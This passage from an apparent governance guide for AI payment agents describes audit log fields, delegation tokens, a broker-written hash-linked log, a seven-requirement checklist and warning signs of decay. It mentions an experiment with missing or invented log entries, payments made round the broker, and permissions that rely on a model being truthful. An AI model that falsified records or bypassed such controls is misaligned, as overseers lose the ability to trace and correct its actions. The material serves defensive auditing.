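The tests of legitimate payments should include awkward cases, such as a supplier whose new account the finance director really has approved, or an honest invoice that mentions an approval. Both payments should succeed, the first to the new account and the second to the account in the register.

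### Tracing a payment back to Alice

An auditor starts with a payment on the bank statement and needs to find out who authorised it. If the payment agent made the payment with a token from the invoice agent, the log entry could contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Origin | Alice, her login session and invoice task 318 |
| Chain of authority | Alice to the invoice agent to the payment agent, with both token IDs and the limits at each step |
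| Proposed call | Pay supplier 2047 €4,200 |
| Sources | Hashes of the invoice and the register entry |
| Decision | Allowed, with the time, the rule and the policy version |
| Human approval | Not required, or the approver, the time and what the screen showed |
| Executed call | The account, the amount and the bank's reference number |
| Link | Hash of the previous log entry |

The auditor looks up the bank's reference number and follows the token IDs back to Alice's login. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a record naming only the payment agent would not show whose authority the agent used. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) recommends recording the proposed and executed calls separately, which would expose any change between them. It leaves out the model's raw reasoning.

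Storing the previous entry's hash in each log entry makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't reveal an action that was never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 missing or invented entries. A hash-linked log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. The broker should therefore write the log instead of the agent's software.

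Someone makes a payment at the simulated bank without going through the broker, to check that comparing this log with the bank's records reveals it. A colleague who did not build the system then picks another payment and tries to trace it to Alice without asking the developers.

Tracing is much harder when an agent from another company takes part, because each company keeps its own log. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a design for auditing what agents do across the internet, but it is still an Internet-Draft.

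### The seven requirements and the checklist

Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements from their review of 89 sources and add a checklist of eight questions to answer before deployment. The table combines the two, adapted to Alice's company.

| Requirement | Question for the company |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Can the system itself trace every important action to a named person? |
| Explicit delegation | Can a reviewer read exactly what authority the payment agent received? |
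| Attenuation | Is that authority narrower than the invoice agent's? |
| Limits on combined use | Could two permitted tools together reveal more than the task needs, and does anything prevent this? |
| Validity in time | If Alice cancels the task, do waiting calls stop too? |
| Enforcement at each call | Does a payment proposed after the agent has read an invoice get an extra check? Does any permission depend on the model being truthful about its purpose? |
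| Tamper-resistant records | Can Alice dispute a payment afterwards, using a record of what influenced it? |

The remaining question is whether a person without technical training can understand what they are approving. The company should answer each question with evidence, such as a policy, a log entry or a test result.

According to Surapani and colleagues, most deployments still lack a good answer to questions about combined tools or about permissions that depend on the model's truthfulness. A company with a single agent and a fixed set of tools can start with attributability, enforcement and records. The other requirements become more urgent when agents delegate to each other or work across companies.

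### Signs of a failing deployment

A deployment can pass these tests and get worse later. Several signs are visible without another attack test:

- **Broad tokens that last for months.** Staff may have extended a token to end a series of refusals.
- **Shared accounts.** If three agents use the same login, the log cannot show which one made a payment.
- **Approvals within seconds.** A finance director who approves a new account in four seconds has not called the supplier.
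- **Payments without a log entry.** Somebody has found a way round the broker.
- **Frequent emergency access.** If staff use it every week, the normal policy probably blocks work they need to do.
- **No refusals at all.** The policy may allow too much, or the agent's calls may no longer reach the broker. Sending one expired token a day would reveal the second problem.

The company should also repeat the model tests regularly, in case the provider has changed the model.
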